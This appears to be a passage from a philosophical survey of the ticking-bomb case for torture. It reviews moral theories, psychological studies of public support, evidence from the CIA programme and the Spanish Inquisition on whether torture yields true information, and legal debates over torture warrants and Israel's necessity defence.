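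Other theories treat the same figures differently. Nagel would permit torture only if the reasons for it were "extremely certain", and a 7 per cent chance of success clearly doesn't meet that standard. McMahan thinks the most important question is whether the captive is responsible for a real threat. If captors tortured a hundred prisoners on evidence like this, about fifty-two of them would have no part in any real plot, and about sixty-six would not know where a bomb was. The captors would stop about seven bombs, four of which they could have stopped by asking questions. A consequentialist can approve of the torture because it stops three extra bombs, if each would have killed a thousand people, but someone who believes in rights must also consider the fifty-two prisoners who had no part in a plot.

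The captors' confidence should also fall as the torture goes on. At the start there is about a 34 per cent chance that the prisoner knows where the bomb is. Suppose a prisoner who knew would have a 30 per cent chance of revealing it in the first session, and this one reveals nothing. The chance that he knows falls to 26 per cent, because a prisoner who doesn't know the location is more likely to reveal nothing than one who does. Each further session is harder to justify than the one before, unless the captors learn something new.

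Real torturers may reason the other way. Harvard Magazine's *Torturers think victims expressing pain are guilty* (2010) describes an experiment by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in which people listened to a woman under suspicion as she held her hand in very cold water. She never confessed, but in one version she stayed calm and in the other she complained more and more of pain. Listeners who were taking part in the session thought she was more likely to be guilty when she complained of pain. Gray and Wegner attribute this to the listeners' need to justify their own involvement. People who only heard a recording, and had no part in her treatment, tended to take her pain as a sign of innocence.

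### What people respond to

Support for torture varies widely with the question asked. Luban quotes Alan Dershowitz, who reported that when he asked audiences after September 2001 who would support non-lethal torture in a ticking bomb case, nearly everyone raised a hand. Yet in a November 2001 survey that Luban also cites, only 32 per cent of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. In a January 2005 poll of 1,008 American adults, which Scheppele reports, 59 per cent opposed letting the government torture known terrorists, even if the terrorists knew about future attacks and the government thought torture was necessary. Many people therefore seem to accept torture in the ticking bomb case but reject it as a policy, though a show of hands at a lecture is not a proper survey.

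Several experiments have tested which features of a case make people support torture. Joseph Spino and Denise Cummins (2014), in *The Ticking Time Bomb*, gave hundreds of people online different versions of the story. Support for torture fell in versions where it would probably not work or the interrogators had other methods. It rose in versions where the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb, and a belief that he was more likely to know the bomb's location did not explain the rise. Spino and Cummins conclude that people often endorse torture as a punishment.

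This conclusion goes further than the evidence. McMahan also thinks it matters whether the suspect planted the bomb, but for a reason unrelated to punishment. *Is it fair to kill one to save five* (Conway and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a firefighter who can rescue five people only by trapping a sixth. If the sixth person started the fire, trapping him may well seem fairer, even to someone with no wish to see him suffer. People who would rather torture a bomber than a bystander may likewise be thinking about who should bear the harm that the rescue requires.

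An experiment by Kevin Carlsmith and Avani Sood is harder for McMahan to explain, because the suspect's crimes had nothing to do with the information the interrogators wanted. Carlsmith describes it in *Torture's attraction is not information* (2008). About a thousand people, broadly representative of the United States, read about Ahmad Farid, a fictional Afghan goatherd whom American and allied forces had detained. Some read that he had always been a simple goatherd, and others that he had once fought with the insurgents and killed coalition soldiers. The chance that he had useful information ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. The participants then said whether he should be punished and how harshly he should be interrogated, on a scale from mild questioning to waterboarding.

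The severity they recommended depended closely on what Farid had done in the past and very little on whether he was likely to know anything. Carlsmith and Sood report in *The fine line between interrogation and retribution* (2009) that his past affected the answers through people's view of his moral character, not through their beliefs about whether the interrogation would succeed. The answers about punishment and interrogation had a correlation of 0.65, so one set accounts for only about 42 per cent of the variation in the other, which is too little for Carlsmith to call them largely interchangeable. Even so, ignoring the difference between a prisoner who knows nothing and one who almost certainly knows something is a mistake on any view that justifies torture by the lives it saves. It is also a mistake on McMahan's view, because he thinks nobody is liable to suffering that does nothing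 to avert a threat.

Later studies support this. Liberman (2013), in *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, found that American undergraduates who believed in retribution were more likely to support torturing detainees, even after he allowed for their politics and beliefs about whether force works. *"And if it doesn't work they deserve it anyway"* (2023) reports three studies that tested this more directly. Participants were more willing to torture a detainee with a violent past who probably had no life-saving information than one with a non-violent past who probably did. A person who cared only about saving lives would choose the second detainee.

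People also bring their own beliefs about torture into the story. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (Hassner, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which the great majority of the American adults surveyed thought torture was a quick and effective way to get information from detainees who had it. Suggesting that the information might be fragmentary or out of date did not change their minds. Spino and Cummins did reduce support for torture, but they did so by making its probable failure part of the story. Someone who already thinks torture works may not notice that its success is an assumption.

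Wolfendale suspects that people's intuitions about torturing guilty terrorists reflect what they think the terrorists deserve, not what the terrorists are liable to, as McMahan believes. The experiments give her some support. Readers can test their own intuitions by imagining two equally wicked murderers who both know where a bomb is and refuse to say. The first planted it. The second committed his murders years ago in another country, had nothing to do with this bomb, and overheard its location in prison. They deserve the same, but only the first is responsible for the danger. Readers who are just as ready to torture the second man are probably responding to desert or to the lives at stake. Those who think torturing him is much harder to justify have some reason to believe that liability is affecting their judgement.

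These experiments are a good reason to distrust a poll about the case. They are weaker evidence against the considered verdict of someone who has noticed the desire to punish and tried to set it aside, though people seldom know how well they have succeeded. Not every argument for torturing the bomber depends on that verdict. An act utilitarian infers it from a general theory, and McMahan also argues from the permissibility of killing in self-defence. Allhoff's argument against Kant is much more vulnerable to the experiments, because he treats the verdict as self-evident. If part of its appeal comes from a wish to see the terrorist suffer, we should be less confident in using it to refute a moral theory.

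## Whether torture produces true information

In the example with invented probabilities, torture became worse than ordinary questioning once a captive's chance of telling the truth in time fell from 30 to 15 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and some arguments about torture depend on it much more than others.

An act consequentialist can justify torture only if it does better than the alternatives, since prisoners sometimes tell the truth without being tortured, and only if it does so by enough to make up for the suffering it causes. McMahan's argument from liability has a similar requirement, since he thinks nobody is liable to harm that is unnecessary or averts nothing. Steinhoff requires less, because he accepts defensive force with only a slim chance of success when nothing better is available. Nagel requires far more, because he demands extreme certainty. Charles Fried's absolute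 ban doesn't depend on whether torture works, but Michael Davis's practical absolutism partly does.

Fritz Allhoff thinks evidence about real interrogations is irrelevant, because it turns a question about imaginary ticking bomb cases into one "about the world". Al-Rodhan (2022), in *The wrongs, harms, and ineffectiveness of torture*, replies that facts become relevant as soon as we apply a moral principle to a real decision. An official who cites an imaginary case to justify a real interrogation therefore has to show that torture is likely to work.

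### The CIA's prisoners

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Staff of the US Senate Intelligence Committee later spent several years reading more than six million pages of the agency's records. The committee's report, *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation. Seven of the 39 prisoners produced no intelligence in CIA custody. Other prisoners gave accurate information before the CIA used the techniques or without them, and several made things up during or after their use.

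It's unclear whether the techniques worked on the other 32. CIA officers usually started using them as soon as a prisoner arrived, so nobody found out what he would have said under ordinary questioning.

The committee also checked 20 of the most prominent successes that the CIA credited to the techniques, including foiled plots and captured terrorists. It used the CIA's own test, which was whether the techniques had produced life-saving information that was otherwise unavailable. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, a speech she gave as the committee's chair, said that none of the 20 passed. In each case, at least one of these things was true:

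- American agencies had other information that led to the capture or stopped the plot.
- Information from a prisoner who had undergone the techniques played no part.
- The plot didn't exist or posed no real threat.

Feinstein added that the committee never found a real ticking bomb case. But she denied that the study says no prisoner ever gave useful intelligence.

In its 2013 reply to the committee, the CIA (2014) maintained that its claims about 11 of the 20 examples were consistently accurate. It admitted isolated imprecision in four and errors or loose wording in another four. In the last example, it had claimed that prisoners' information helped to stop a planned attack on the American consulate in Karachi, but the information had actually revealed plotting that led the consulate to take more precautions. The CIA still insisted that all 20 examples supported its general claim to have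 obtained unique intelligence that saved lives. The CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) later corrected mistakes in the reply, several of them in these examples. For instance, the CIA had said in the reply that some information about a second shoe bomber was unavailable to it, although the information had appeared in an item for its own daily counterterrorism update.

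Six Republican senators rejected the study. In *Additional Minority Views*, Coburn, Chambliss and colleagues called it a "partisan prosecutor's brief" and complained that the staff had interviewed nobody. For an earlier inquiry into intelligence about Iraq's weapons, the committee had interviewed more than 200 officers. Feinstein explained that a criminal investigation had made new interviews impractical, and that the staff had used records of interviews by the CIA's inspector general. New interviews might have clarified how analysts used particular reports, but the people who ran the programme had strong reasons to say that it worked.

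The two sides disagree less about torture than they seem to. The CIA defended the value of what its prisoners disclosed, saying, for example, that their information helped it recognise the importance of the courier who eventually led it to Osama bin Laden. But it took no position on whether it could have got such information without the techniques, and it admitted that it had never comprehensively studied their effectiveness. Its director, John Brennan, told reporters that the cause-and-effect relationship was "unknowable", according to Roll Call's *CIA Director* (2014). So even if the CIA is right about every example, a consequentialist still can't compare what the techniques produced with what the CIA would have learned without them.

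### Confessions in Spain, Mexico and Iraq

Ron Hassner, a political scientist, studied the Spanish Inquisition because its torturers kept good records and weren't ashamed of them. He examined a manuscript with 1,046 cases from Toledo between 1575 and 1610, and an investigation of secret Jews in Mexico between 1596 and 1601. *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post about his research, reports that the inquisitors tortured 123 of the Toledo suspects. About 36 of them (29 per cent) confessed, and every confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to lead to a conviction.

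Spanish inquisitors first built a case from other sources, sometimes over years. During torture, they usually asked no questions and only told the suspect to tell the truth, so that he couldn't repeat back what they wanted to hear. Hassner found that tortured and untortured witnesses gave matching information about collaborators, places and events, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020).

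This is good evidence that torture can produce the truth, because someone who doesn't know the charges will find it hard to invent the right names and places. It isn't conclusive, since the untortured witnesses were also afraid of the Inquisition, and people in a small community might name the same neighbours whether or not they were guilty. The 29 per cent figure is also a poor guide to how often torture would work in an emergency, because the inquisitors tortured people against whom they already had strong evidence, and we can't tell how many of those who stayed silent had nothing to confess.

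In *Anatomy of Torture*, Hassner (2022) stresses that the inquisitors used torture to test information they already had, not to discover anything startling. In *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a summary of his work, he writes that torture sometimes forced people to reveal important truths they would otherwise have kept secret, but that it was slow and tended to yield only fragments. He concludes that torture has never found a ticking bomb and never will, but old archives can't support that prediction. In the Mook kidnapping, police found a hidden child because they had beaten the kidnapper, and the location of a bomb could in principle be just as simple a secret.

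In *How Torture Fails*, Einolf (2022) examined testimony from 57 survivors of torture in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Most said they had resisted and revealed nothing. Some innocent people confessed falsely, and some opponents of the regime told the truth at first, then made things up when the torture continued. Those who resisted said they did so mainly because they knew the regime relied on confessions to convict people and they expected that talking would only bring more torture.

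Survivors may remember themselves as braver than they were, and those who betrayed friends have a reason to hide it. The regime also wanted confessions for its courts, while the captors in a ticking bomb case want only a location. But the survivors' second reason for staying silent could apply to any interrogation.

### The promise to stop

According to *The economics of torture* (2009), the economist Roger Koppl argued in 2005 that torture gets reliable information only if the torturers can recognise the truth and can credibly promise to stop once they hear it. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) assumes that captors can check every answer, and shows mathematically how serious a problem the promise to stop still is.

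In their model, a captor doesn't know whether his captive has any information. In each round he demands some, and the captive either provides it or suffers. Torture also has drawbacks for the captor, such as his own revulsion, the risk of prosecution, or the loss of time that he could spend on another prisoner.

If the captor could bind himself in advance, torture might work well. He would threaten a fixed amount of pain and promise to stop if the captive disclosed a fixed amount of information, and a captive who preferred talking to suffering would talk at once. But a captor who can change his mind faces this problem:

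1. When a captive discloses something, the captor learns that he is informed. The lives at stake, which seemed to justify starting the torture, now seem to justify demanding more.
2. So an informed captive expects that if he talks, the captor will press him for everything else he knows.
3. When a captive stays silent, the captor becomes less confident that he knows anything.
4. Because torture is costly, the captor stops once his confidence falls far enough.
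5. So a captive can end the torture by holding out for a limited number of rounds, however valuable his information is.
6. So the captor can't make him disclose more than he would give up to avoid those rounds.

Baliga and Ely calculate an upper limit on the number of rounds. Let *p* be the captor's initial confidence that the captive is informed, *s* the harm that one round does to the captive, and *c* its cost to the captor. The limit is the largest whole number *k* for which

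(1 − *p*) × [*c*/(*s* + *c*) + *c*/(2*s* + *c*) + … + *c*/(*ks* + *c*)] ≤ *p*

Suppose a round of torture is as bad for the captor as for the captive, and there is an even chance that the captive is informed. The captor can then credibly threaten at most two rounds. This limit stays the same when the rounds are shorter, so a captor who reconsiders every minute instead of every day can credibly threaten only two minutes of torture instead of two days. As the rounds get shorter, the value of torture falls to zero.

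This result depends heavily on the captor's doubts. If the other assumptions stay the same, the limit is 81 rounds when he is 80 per cent confident and 12,365 when he is 90 per cent confident, which is more than eight days of one-minute rounds. The limit also rises if the captor is less averse to torturing people. Actual torture might end much sooner, but the higher limits leave far more room for effective threats when the evidence is strong. Captors often have reason for doubt. According to *Torturing Without a Parachute*, an article by critics of the CIA's programme, 26 of the agency's 119 prisoners should not have been in custody under its own rules.

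Baliga and Ely find that torture can be more valuable against a continuing threat than against a ticking bomb. A deadline helps the captor in one way, because a captive who talks near the end knows that his captor has little time to demand more. But the captor then has to wait until near the end to begin, so he gets less information.

They also consider ways round the problem. Handing the prisoner to someone who enjoys torture would make the threat to continue credible, but that person wouldn't stop when the prisoner talked. Keeping a harsher method in reserve makes a milder one less effective, because a prisoner who starts to talk can expect the captor to use the harsher one to get the rest. Small payments for information work better, since the captor pays only when he gets something and can stop whenever he likes.

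The model fits members of a terrorist network better than it fits kidnappers. Someone who knows many names and plans can reasonably fear that one answer will lead to another demand. A kidnapper has one important secret, and the police have little reason to keep hurting him once they have the child. Magnus Gäfgen, who gave in to a threat within minutes, couldn't expect silence to convince the police that he knew nothing, because they had watched him collect the ransom.

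*Torture Is Not a Game* criticises a similar model by the political scientist John Schiemann. It argues that treating torture mainly as a strategic contest between two players hides what torture is, and might encourage officials to use such models to improve torture. A captive can still think before the pain starts and when it pauses, though he may be unable to calculate anything while in agony. The Iraqi survivors seem to have reasoned much as Baliga and Ely describe. Similar reasoning seems to lie behind an al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote, which warns captured members that giving a little information will make the torture worse.

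### Stress and memory

The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues that torture damages the memory and judgement people need to answer truthfully. He writes in *The captive brain* (O'Mara, 2018) that extreme stress forces the brain out of the narrow range in which it works well, so torturers get more false information mixed in with the true. Al-Rodhan, who draws on O'Mara's work, gives three reasons to doubt that torture produces the truth. Captives can bear more pain than people suppose, especially if they are devoted to a cause or can mentally detach from what is happening. They also learn that talking brings relief whether or not what they say is true, because torturers usually pause to listen. Finally, prolonged stress harms the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which people need to remember events and make decisions.

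Al-Rodhan concludes that torture is highly unlikely to help save lives, which is more than this evidence can establish. Poor memory matters more for some questions than for others. An exhausted prisoner might muddle names and dates but still know which building the bomb is in. A captive who expects his captors to check his answer also has a reason to tell the truth, even if a lie would bring a short rest. But a lie can do great damage before anyone disproves it. Baliga and Ely quote Lawrence Wilkerson, a former State Department official, who said that a prisoner called al-Libi had invented links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda to make his torture stop.

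Another difficulty, raised by the legal scholar Gregg Bloche, is that the original experiments on stress were milder than the CIA's treatment of its prisoners, and a tortured prisoner's stronger motive to talk might outweigh the damage to his memory. *Torturing Without a Parachute* reports this argument but replies that harsher stress would probably damage memory even more. Both effects could be real, and mild experiments can't show which would be larger in an interrogation room.

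### Questioning without force

How well torture works matters less to a consequentialist if another method works better. *Torturing Without a Parachute* describes an analysis by Laurence Alison and colleagues of 418 recorded interviews with 29 terrorism suspects. Interviewers got better results when they used motivational interviewing, which draws on a person's own reasons for talking, than when they treated the suspect even slightly badly. An experiment compared businesslike questioning with the friendly approach of Hanns Scharff, a German air force interrogator in the Second World War. Participants questioned in Scharff's way disclosed more new information and underestimated how much they had disclosed. Al-Rodhan cites another study in which building rapport led prisoners to disclose meaningful information earlier and more fully.

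None of these studies compared rapport with torture. The recorded interviews involved only 29 people, and it is easier to be pleasant to a suspect who is already cooperating, so the disclosures may have caused some of the interviewers' good behaviour. Still, the CIA's experience points in a similar direction. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, its officers repeatedly judged that the best way to get intelligence was to confront prisoners with what the agency already knew.

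Bloche (2017), in *Toward a Science of Torture?*, finds no evidence that torture is more effective than lawful interrogation, and some reason to think that methods based on the psychology of memory and persuasion work best. This is a fair reading of the research. It gives officials a strong reason to train skilled interviewers, but it doesn't settle what they should do if a skilled interviewer has failed and only an hour remains to get the information.

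### Why nobody can run the experiment

To properly compare torture with questioning, researchers would need many prisoners and an independent way to find out what each one knew. They would have to choose at random whom to torture, then count the true and false answers. No ethical researcher could do this. Volunteers wouldn't be a good substitute, because they can leave at any time and have no real comrades to betray. Bloche therefore thinks that science can't settle whether torture is more effective than lawful methods.

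*Torturing Without a Parachute* replies that nobody needs a randomised trial to know that parachutes save lives, and that scientists in many fields learn from observation and theory. This is true, but the benefit of parachutes is easy to see because people who fall from aircraft without one nearly always die. Many prisoners talk without torture, so it is very hard to judge how much difference torture makes without a comparison group.

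Figures on false confessions can easily mislead. According to the article, studies have linked coercive interrogation to false confessions in up to 20 per cent of cases. But a source in its notes reports that false confessions played a part in 20 to 25 per cent of cases in which a convicted person was later exonerated. That figure doesn't measure how often coercion makes an innocent person confess, let alone how often torture does.

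Secrecy makes the record worse. The CIA destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations in 2005, and most of the Senate committee's 6,700-page report is still classified. Officials may hide failures to avoid disgrace or prosecution, and successes to protect their sources. When they release stories, they usually choose ones that make torture look useful. Human rights groups hear mostly from survivors, who are more likely to describe a false confession or a refusal to talk than a true answer that led to a friend's arrest.

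The choice of prisoners can also distort a comparison in either direction. Torture may look less effective than it is if interrogators use it only on people who have refused to answer questions, because these are the most stubborn prisoners. It may look more effective than it is if they use it on the most senior members of a group, who know more.

The claim that torture never works is therefore too strong. The Inquisition's records count against it, and so does the Mook kidnapping, if the beating was severe enough to be torture. But occasional success doesn't make torture a dependable method, and nobody has shown that it gets more of the truth than good questioning does. Because the captive's suffering is certain and the extra information isn't, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to torture him. An interrogator might meet that burden if he has a guilty kidnapper, a single fact to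 discover and no other method left. Pointing out that torture has sometimes succeeded isn't enough when he merely suspects that a prisoner knows something useful.

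## Whether a justified act should be a legal one

Police officers may be morally justified in torturing a guilty kidnapper if they need one fact from him and have tried everything else. It doesn't follow that the law should allow it. A law that permitted torture would also apply to officers who had the wrong man, hadn't tried anything else, or were lying about their reasons.

### Why the law can forbid a justified act

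In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller calls the law a blunt instrument because a few general rules have to cover many people and situations. A driver slightly above the speed limit on an empty road may endanger nobody, but she still has to pay the fine. Miller also mentions shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy to avoid starving. A court convicted them of murder, even though they may have had a moral excuse. The authorities commuted their sentence, but nobody suggested adding an exception to the law.

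McMahan is more concerned about who would apply an exception. He thinks the law should permit torture exactly where morality does if everyone would obey it perfectly. But officials who want to torture someone decide for themselves whether the exception applies, states protect their own torturers, and other countries can seldom punish a powerful state.

Lang raises a problem for people who think torture is sometimes morally justified but want the law to ban it entirely. Suppose a man could save a poisoner's victim by torturing the poisoner, but the law forbids it. Either he may break the law, or his duty to obey it makes the torture wrong. McMahan and Miller can say that he may break the law and that legislators were still right to pass it, because he is judging one act while they must consider thousands. Lang replies that nobody would accept the same argument for a ban on killing in self-defence,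 since that ban would plainly be unjust. The best answer is the rule utilitarian's, that people lose much less from a ban on torture than they would from a ban on self-defence.

International law already bans torture completely. In *Consideration of Reports Submitted by States Parties*, the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention against Torture, quotes the treaty's rule that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever may be invoked as a justification of torture." Article 2 specifically rules out war, the threat of war, political instability and orders from a superior as justifications. Article 4 requires states to make torture a crime with penalties that reflect its gravity. A country that has joined the Convention therefore can't license torture without violating it, but we can still ask whether the ban is a good rule.

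### Torture warrants

Alan Dershowitz proposed that American officials should need a judge's permission before they torture anyone. According to The Nation's *The Torturer's Apprentice*, the prisoner would have immunity from prosecution based on what he disclosed, and the warrant would allow only non-lethal methods. A judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and review it thoroughly later, as Dershowitz explains in *Warming up to torture*. His argument is roughly this:

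1. Officials who believe that torture could prevent a terrible attack will use it, whatever the law says.
2. When they do it secretly, nobody can hold them to account.
3. If they needed written approval that would eventually become public, they would torture less often and less severely.
4. So a democracy that can't eliminate torture should require warrants.

Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, insists that he wants as little torture as possible. In a reply to a critic, he adds that opponents could challenge an open system of warrants in court, but not a secret practice.

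But judges probably would not refuse many requests. A judge would have a few minutes to decide, would hear only from officials who said that people were about to die, and would share the blame if she refused and a bomb went off. The first premise is also in tension with the third, because officials who would break a complete ban might also torture without a warrant. Dershowitz could reply that they would respect a procedure that gave them what they needed in the strongest cases. That is plausible, but then warrants would reduce illegal torture partly by making some of it legal.

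Miller rejects the comparison between torture warrants and warrants for tapping telephones. Tapping is a much smaller wrong and is easier to limit. Police can keep a recording confidential, whereas an interrogator whose prisoner stays silent has a reason to hurt him more. Any system of warrants will also lead to mistakes, and we can accept tapping some innocent people's telephones to prevent serious crimes, but not torturing them. Miller compares torture with perjury. Lying under oath might be justified in an extraordinary emergency, but nobody suggests courts should issue permits for it.

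Dershowitz reports that Israeli judges were horrified at the idea of approving torture themselves. He has a point if they objected only to their own involvement while interrogators went on torturing people. But a better reason for a judge to refuse is that her signature would make the courts part of the torture.

### The law's rejection of brutality

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron develops this idea in *Torture and Positive Law* (2005). He calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, a rule that represents the purpose of a whole area of law. In a passage Lang quotes, Waldron writes that "Law is not brutal in its operations", and that when it uses force it respects people's dignity and agency. The ban supports many lesser protections, such as the rules against beating suspects and humiliating prisoners. If the law allowed torture, a lawyer would find it harder to argue that a police beating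 was too brutal to be lawful.

Steinhoff answers that we could just as easily interpret the ban in the opposite way. If the police refuse to torture a kidnapper and the child dies, Steinhoff thinks someone could accuse the law of aiding and abetting crime. Lang replies with a case in which police could save five suffocating children only by torturing the kidnapper's innocent mother. Lang argues that police who refuse don't become the kidnapper's accomplices, since they work against criminals in countless other ways. This is a good reply to the charge of complicity, but because the mother is innocent, the example gives no reason to spare the kidnapper himself.

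Waldron's argument is strongest against warrants, which would make torture an official act of the courts. It is weaker against a judge who gives a light sentence to a father who beat his daughter's kidnapper, because the judge can still condemn the beating. *Heaven* points out that the argument also leaves open whether an official might sometimes be right to torture anyway, if he were willing to risk damaging the law.

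In *A Pragmatist Defence of the Ban on Torture*, Thaler (2016) defends the ban as part of the shared practices through which citizens of a liberal democracy reason with one another. He does not claim that it expresses an eternal moral truth. On this view, we can admit that any belief might be mistaken and still refuse to reopen the question of torture in every crisis.

### Legalising torture without torturers

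Steinhoff opposes torture warrants but would extend the ordinary law of defensive force to torture. An officer who tortured a kidnapper to save a child could then plead that he had acted lawfully, as he could if he had shot the kidnapper. Steinhoff compares building institutions for such rare cases to posting a policeman at a remote lake in case a parachutist lands in it.

He points out that most countries permit killing in self-defence without employing people to do it. Miller replies that states have built institutions around defensive killing by the police, who train snipers and write procedures for them. Private citizens seldom hold an attacker captive, so the people who used a right to defensive torture would mostly be police officers and intelligence agents. Lang argues for this reason that legalising torture would by itself institutionalise it to some degree.

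Lang expects such a right to create pressure to use it. If an attack succeeded, people would ask why the police hadn't tortured a suspect when they were legally allowed to. Officers who feared that question would torture more people on weak evidence. Steinhoff could answer that the law would excuse officers only if the torture had been necessary, but they might easily worry more about missing a bomb than about how a court would later judge them.

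A legislature could try to avoid the problem by giving the defence to private people and denying it to officials. This would protect the desperate father without making torture part of any official's job. But it would also let police leave a suspect alone with the victim's family, and it would not protect the police officers in most of the real cases Steinhoff wants to defend.

### A complete legal ban

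McMahan agrees with Steinhoff that torturing a guilty man can be permissible, but he wants a legal ban without exceptions. His argument goes like this:

1. Governments have used torture unjustifiably far more often than justifiably, partly because decent people are reluctant to use it.
2. Any legal permission would make it easier for governments to torture.
3. So any permission would lead to more violations of rights than it prevented.
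4. So the law should forbid torture absolutely.

He thinks the ban must apply to democracies too, because a government that tortures can't persuade others to stop. He also thinks democracies should refuse to train interrogators in torture or buy equipment for it, and should harshly punish interrogators who torture, even under orders.

McMahan compares the ban on torture to gun control. If a country could remove most privately owned handguns, its people would be safer overall, but occasionally someone facing an armed criminal would wish she had one. He thinks we should accept such cases because attacks would be rarer. The comparison shows how a good rule can have a terrible result in a particular case. But everyone bears the risks of guns, whereas the risk of wrongful torture falls mostly on people who resemble the suspects. A citizen who runs no such risk might be safer if the law made exceptions.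 The case for a ban therefore also has to appeal to fairness, because that citizen has no right to have other people tortured to make herself a little safer.

McMahan thinks that in a real ticking bomb case, people would torture the bomber whatever the law said, so he isn't worried that a legal ban would cause the loss of a city. This is close to Dershowitz's first premise, but McMahan concludes that the law needn't provide for such a case. The indirect utilitarian argument in *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* likewise supports a legal right stricter than the moral one.

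### Breaking the law and admitting it

In *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?* (2004), the law professor Oren Gross accepts that officials may have to break the legal ban on torture in a catastrophe. He argues that they should then submit to the judgement of society, which could punish them or approve what they did. According to the blog post *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), approval might take the form of a public pardon or even praise.

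Gross thinks it is better to decide afterwards whether to pardon an official than to ask a judge in advance for permission to torture. An official who can't be sure of a pardon has a strong reason to torture only when he is confident that he must, and the public can learn facts that a judge wouldn't have known. Gross's proposal also subjects politicians with dirty hands to something like the definite penalty that Walzer wanted.

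The public may judge unfairly, however. Two officials might torture suspects on equally good evidence, and one might find a bomb while the other learns that his prisoner was innocent. People would probably forgive only the first, though both made the same decision. Like the people in Carlsmith and Sood's experiment, they may also care more about the prisoner's past than about whether he was likely to know anything. A jury with that attitude would be poor protection for unpopular prisoners.

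Gross's plan also requires the official to come forward and admit what he did. Torturers usually hide what they have done, so the public can't judge it.

### Israel since 1987

Israel has tried both official permission for physical pressure and a legal defence for interrogators who use it. In 1987 a commission led by the former judge Moshe Landau found that General Security Service interrogators had lied in court for years about how they obtained confessions. The commission condemned the lying, but it argued for allowing moderate physical pressure on security prisoners, as Washofsky notes in *War and terrorism in Jewish law*. It described the permitted methods in a secret part of its report. The UN Committee against Torture later found that some of Israel's methods were torture, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Committee Against Torture* (1998).

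In September 1999 Israel's High Court ruled that the General Security Service had no legal authority for the physical interrogation methods it had been using. But the court allowed an interrogator facing prosecution to plead necessity, a general defence for people who break the law to prevent a serious and otherwise unavoidable harm. The defence couldn't be used to authorise methods in advance. The judges thought it might apply even if a bomb wouldn't explode for days or weeks, as long as the danger was certain and nothing else would prevent it.

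Miller presents Israel as a test of torture warrants, but Dershowitz writes that its government and judges rejected his proposal. The Landau system relied on officials' approval and secret guidelines, so its failures are only indirect evidence of what independent judges would do. The system after 1999 is closer to Steinhoff's proposal, because it offers a defence in court without formally authorising anything. It is closer still to Allhoff's view in *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity* that necessity is the best legal framework for the ticking bomb case.

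Interrogators have seldom had to argue the defence in a criminal court. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, reported in 2003 that violence and painful tying were still routine. Prosecutors passed prisoners' complaints to an agent of the security service, who had never found that a colleague tortured a Palestinian "unnecessarily". In the Abu Ghosh case of 2017 and the Tbeish case of 2018, the High Court refused to order criminal investigations of interrogators whom prisoners had accused of torture. Tbeish's interrogators wanted information about hidden weapons, a less immediate threat than the bomb about to explode that philosophers usually imagine.

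In its *Sixth periodic report submitted by Israel under article 19 of the Convention* (2021), the State of Israel said the necessity defence arose in only a very small percentage of interrogations of terrorism suspects. It also said its interrogation methods were confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. The Israeli group PCATI (2022) complained that the government had ignored years of criticism of the defence.

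The Committee against Torture examined Israel again in November 2025. Committee member Peter Vedel Kessing asked whether interrogators were immune if they used cruel or inhuman treatment short of torture to deal with a real threat to life, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Israel's Initiative* (2025). Such immunity would give interrogators a strong reason to deny that their actions were severe enough to be torture. Israel's delegation rejected claims of systematic abuse and said that the army had opened 13 criminal investigations into alleged mistreatment of detainees, with one conviction so far. The Committee found the convicted soldier's seven-month sentence too light, as quoted in Adalah's *Summary of Concluding Observations*.

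The Committee condemned the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and expressed concern about reports that Israel had "a de facto State policy" of organised and widespread torture, which had grown much worse since the attack, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Concluding Observations on Albania, Argentina, Bahrain and Israel* (2025). A press release on Scoop, *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel* (2025), adds that Israel still had no separate crime of torture, that the necessity defence could protect officials, and that interrogators could use undisclosed "special means". The Committee asked Israel to ensure that nobody could invoke exceptional circumstances to justify torture.

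### Whether permission spreads

The necessity defence cannot be blamed for all of this. Many of the recent reports concern beatings, hunger and humiliation in prisons and army camps, which have little to do with finding a bomb. War, anger over a massacre and thousands of new prisoners could have produced such abuse without any legal exception. The Israeli record is clearer evidence that a narrow exception gives prisoners little protection when the methods are secret and security officials investigate one another.

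Evidence from the United States can be used to argue for or against legalizing torture. Miller cites a commission that found in 1931 that police across the country were beating suspects to get confessions, although the law forbade it. Shue writes that when he published his article on torture in 1978, he thought most Americans considered the question closed, but he later learned that the CIA had spent decades funding research on new methods. Dershowitz could use both cases to argue that a ban merely hides torture. Miller argues instead that if police and intelligence agencies torture people even when it is illegal, they would adopt legal torture very readily, and it would then be hard to remove.

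Australia is a better test of whether torture is inevitable. Miller reports that police and prison officers there once routinely beat people, and that the country has greatly reduced the practice. He thinks reducing it requires a legal ban, determined leaders, good training, recorded interviews and outside inspection. This counts against Dershowitz's first premise, at least for ordinary policing, though it doesn't show what Australian officers would do if a city were in danger.

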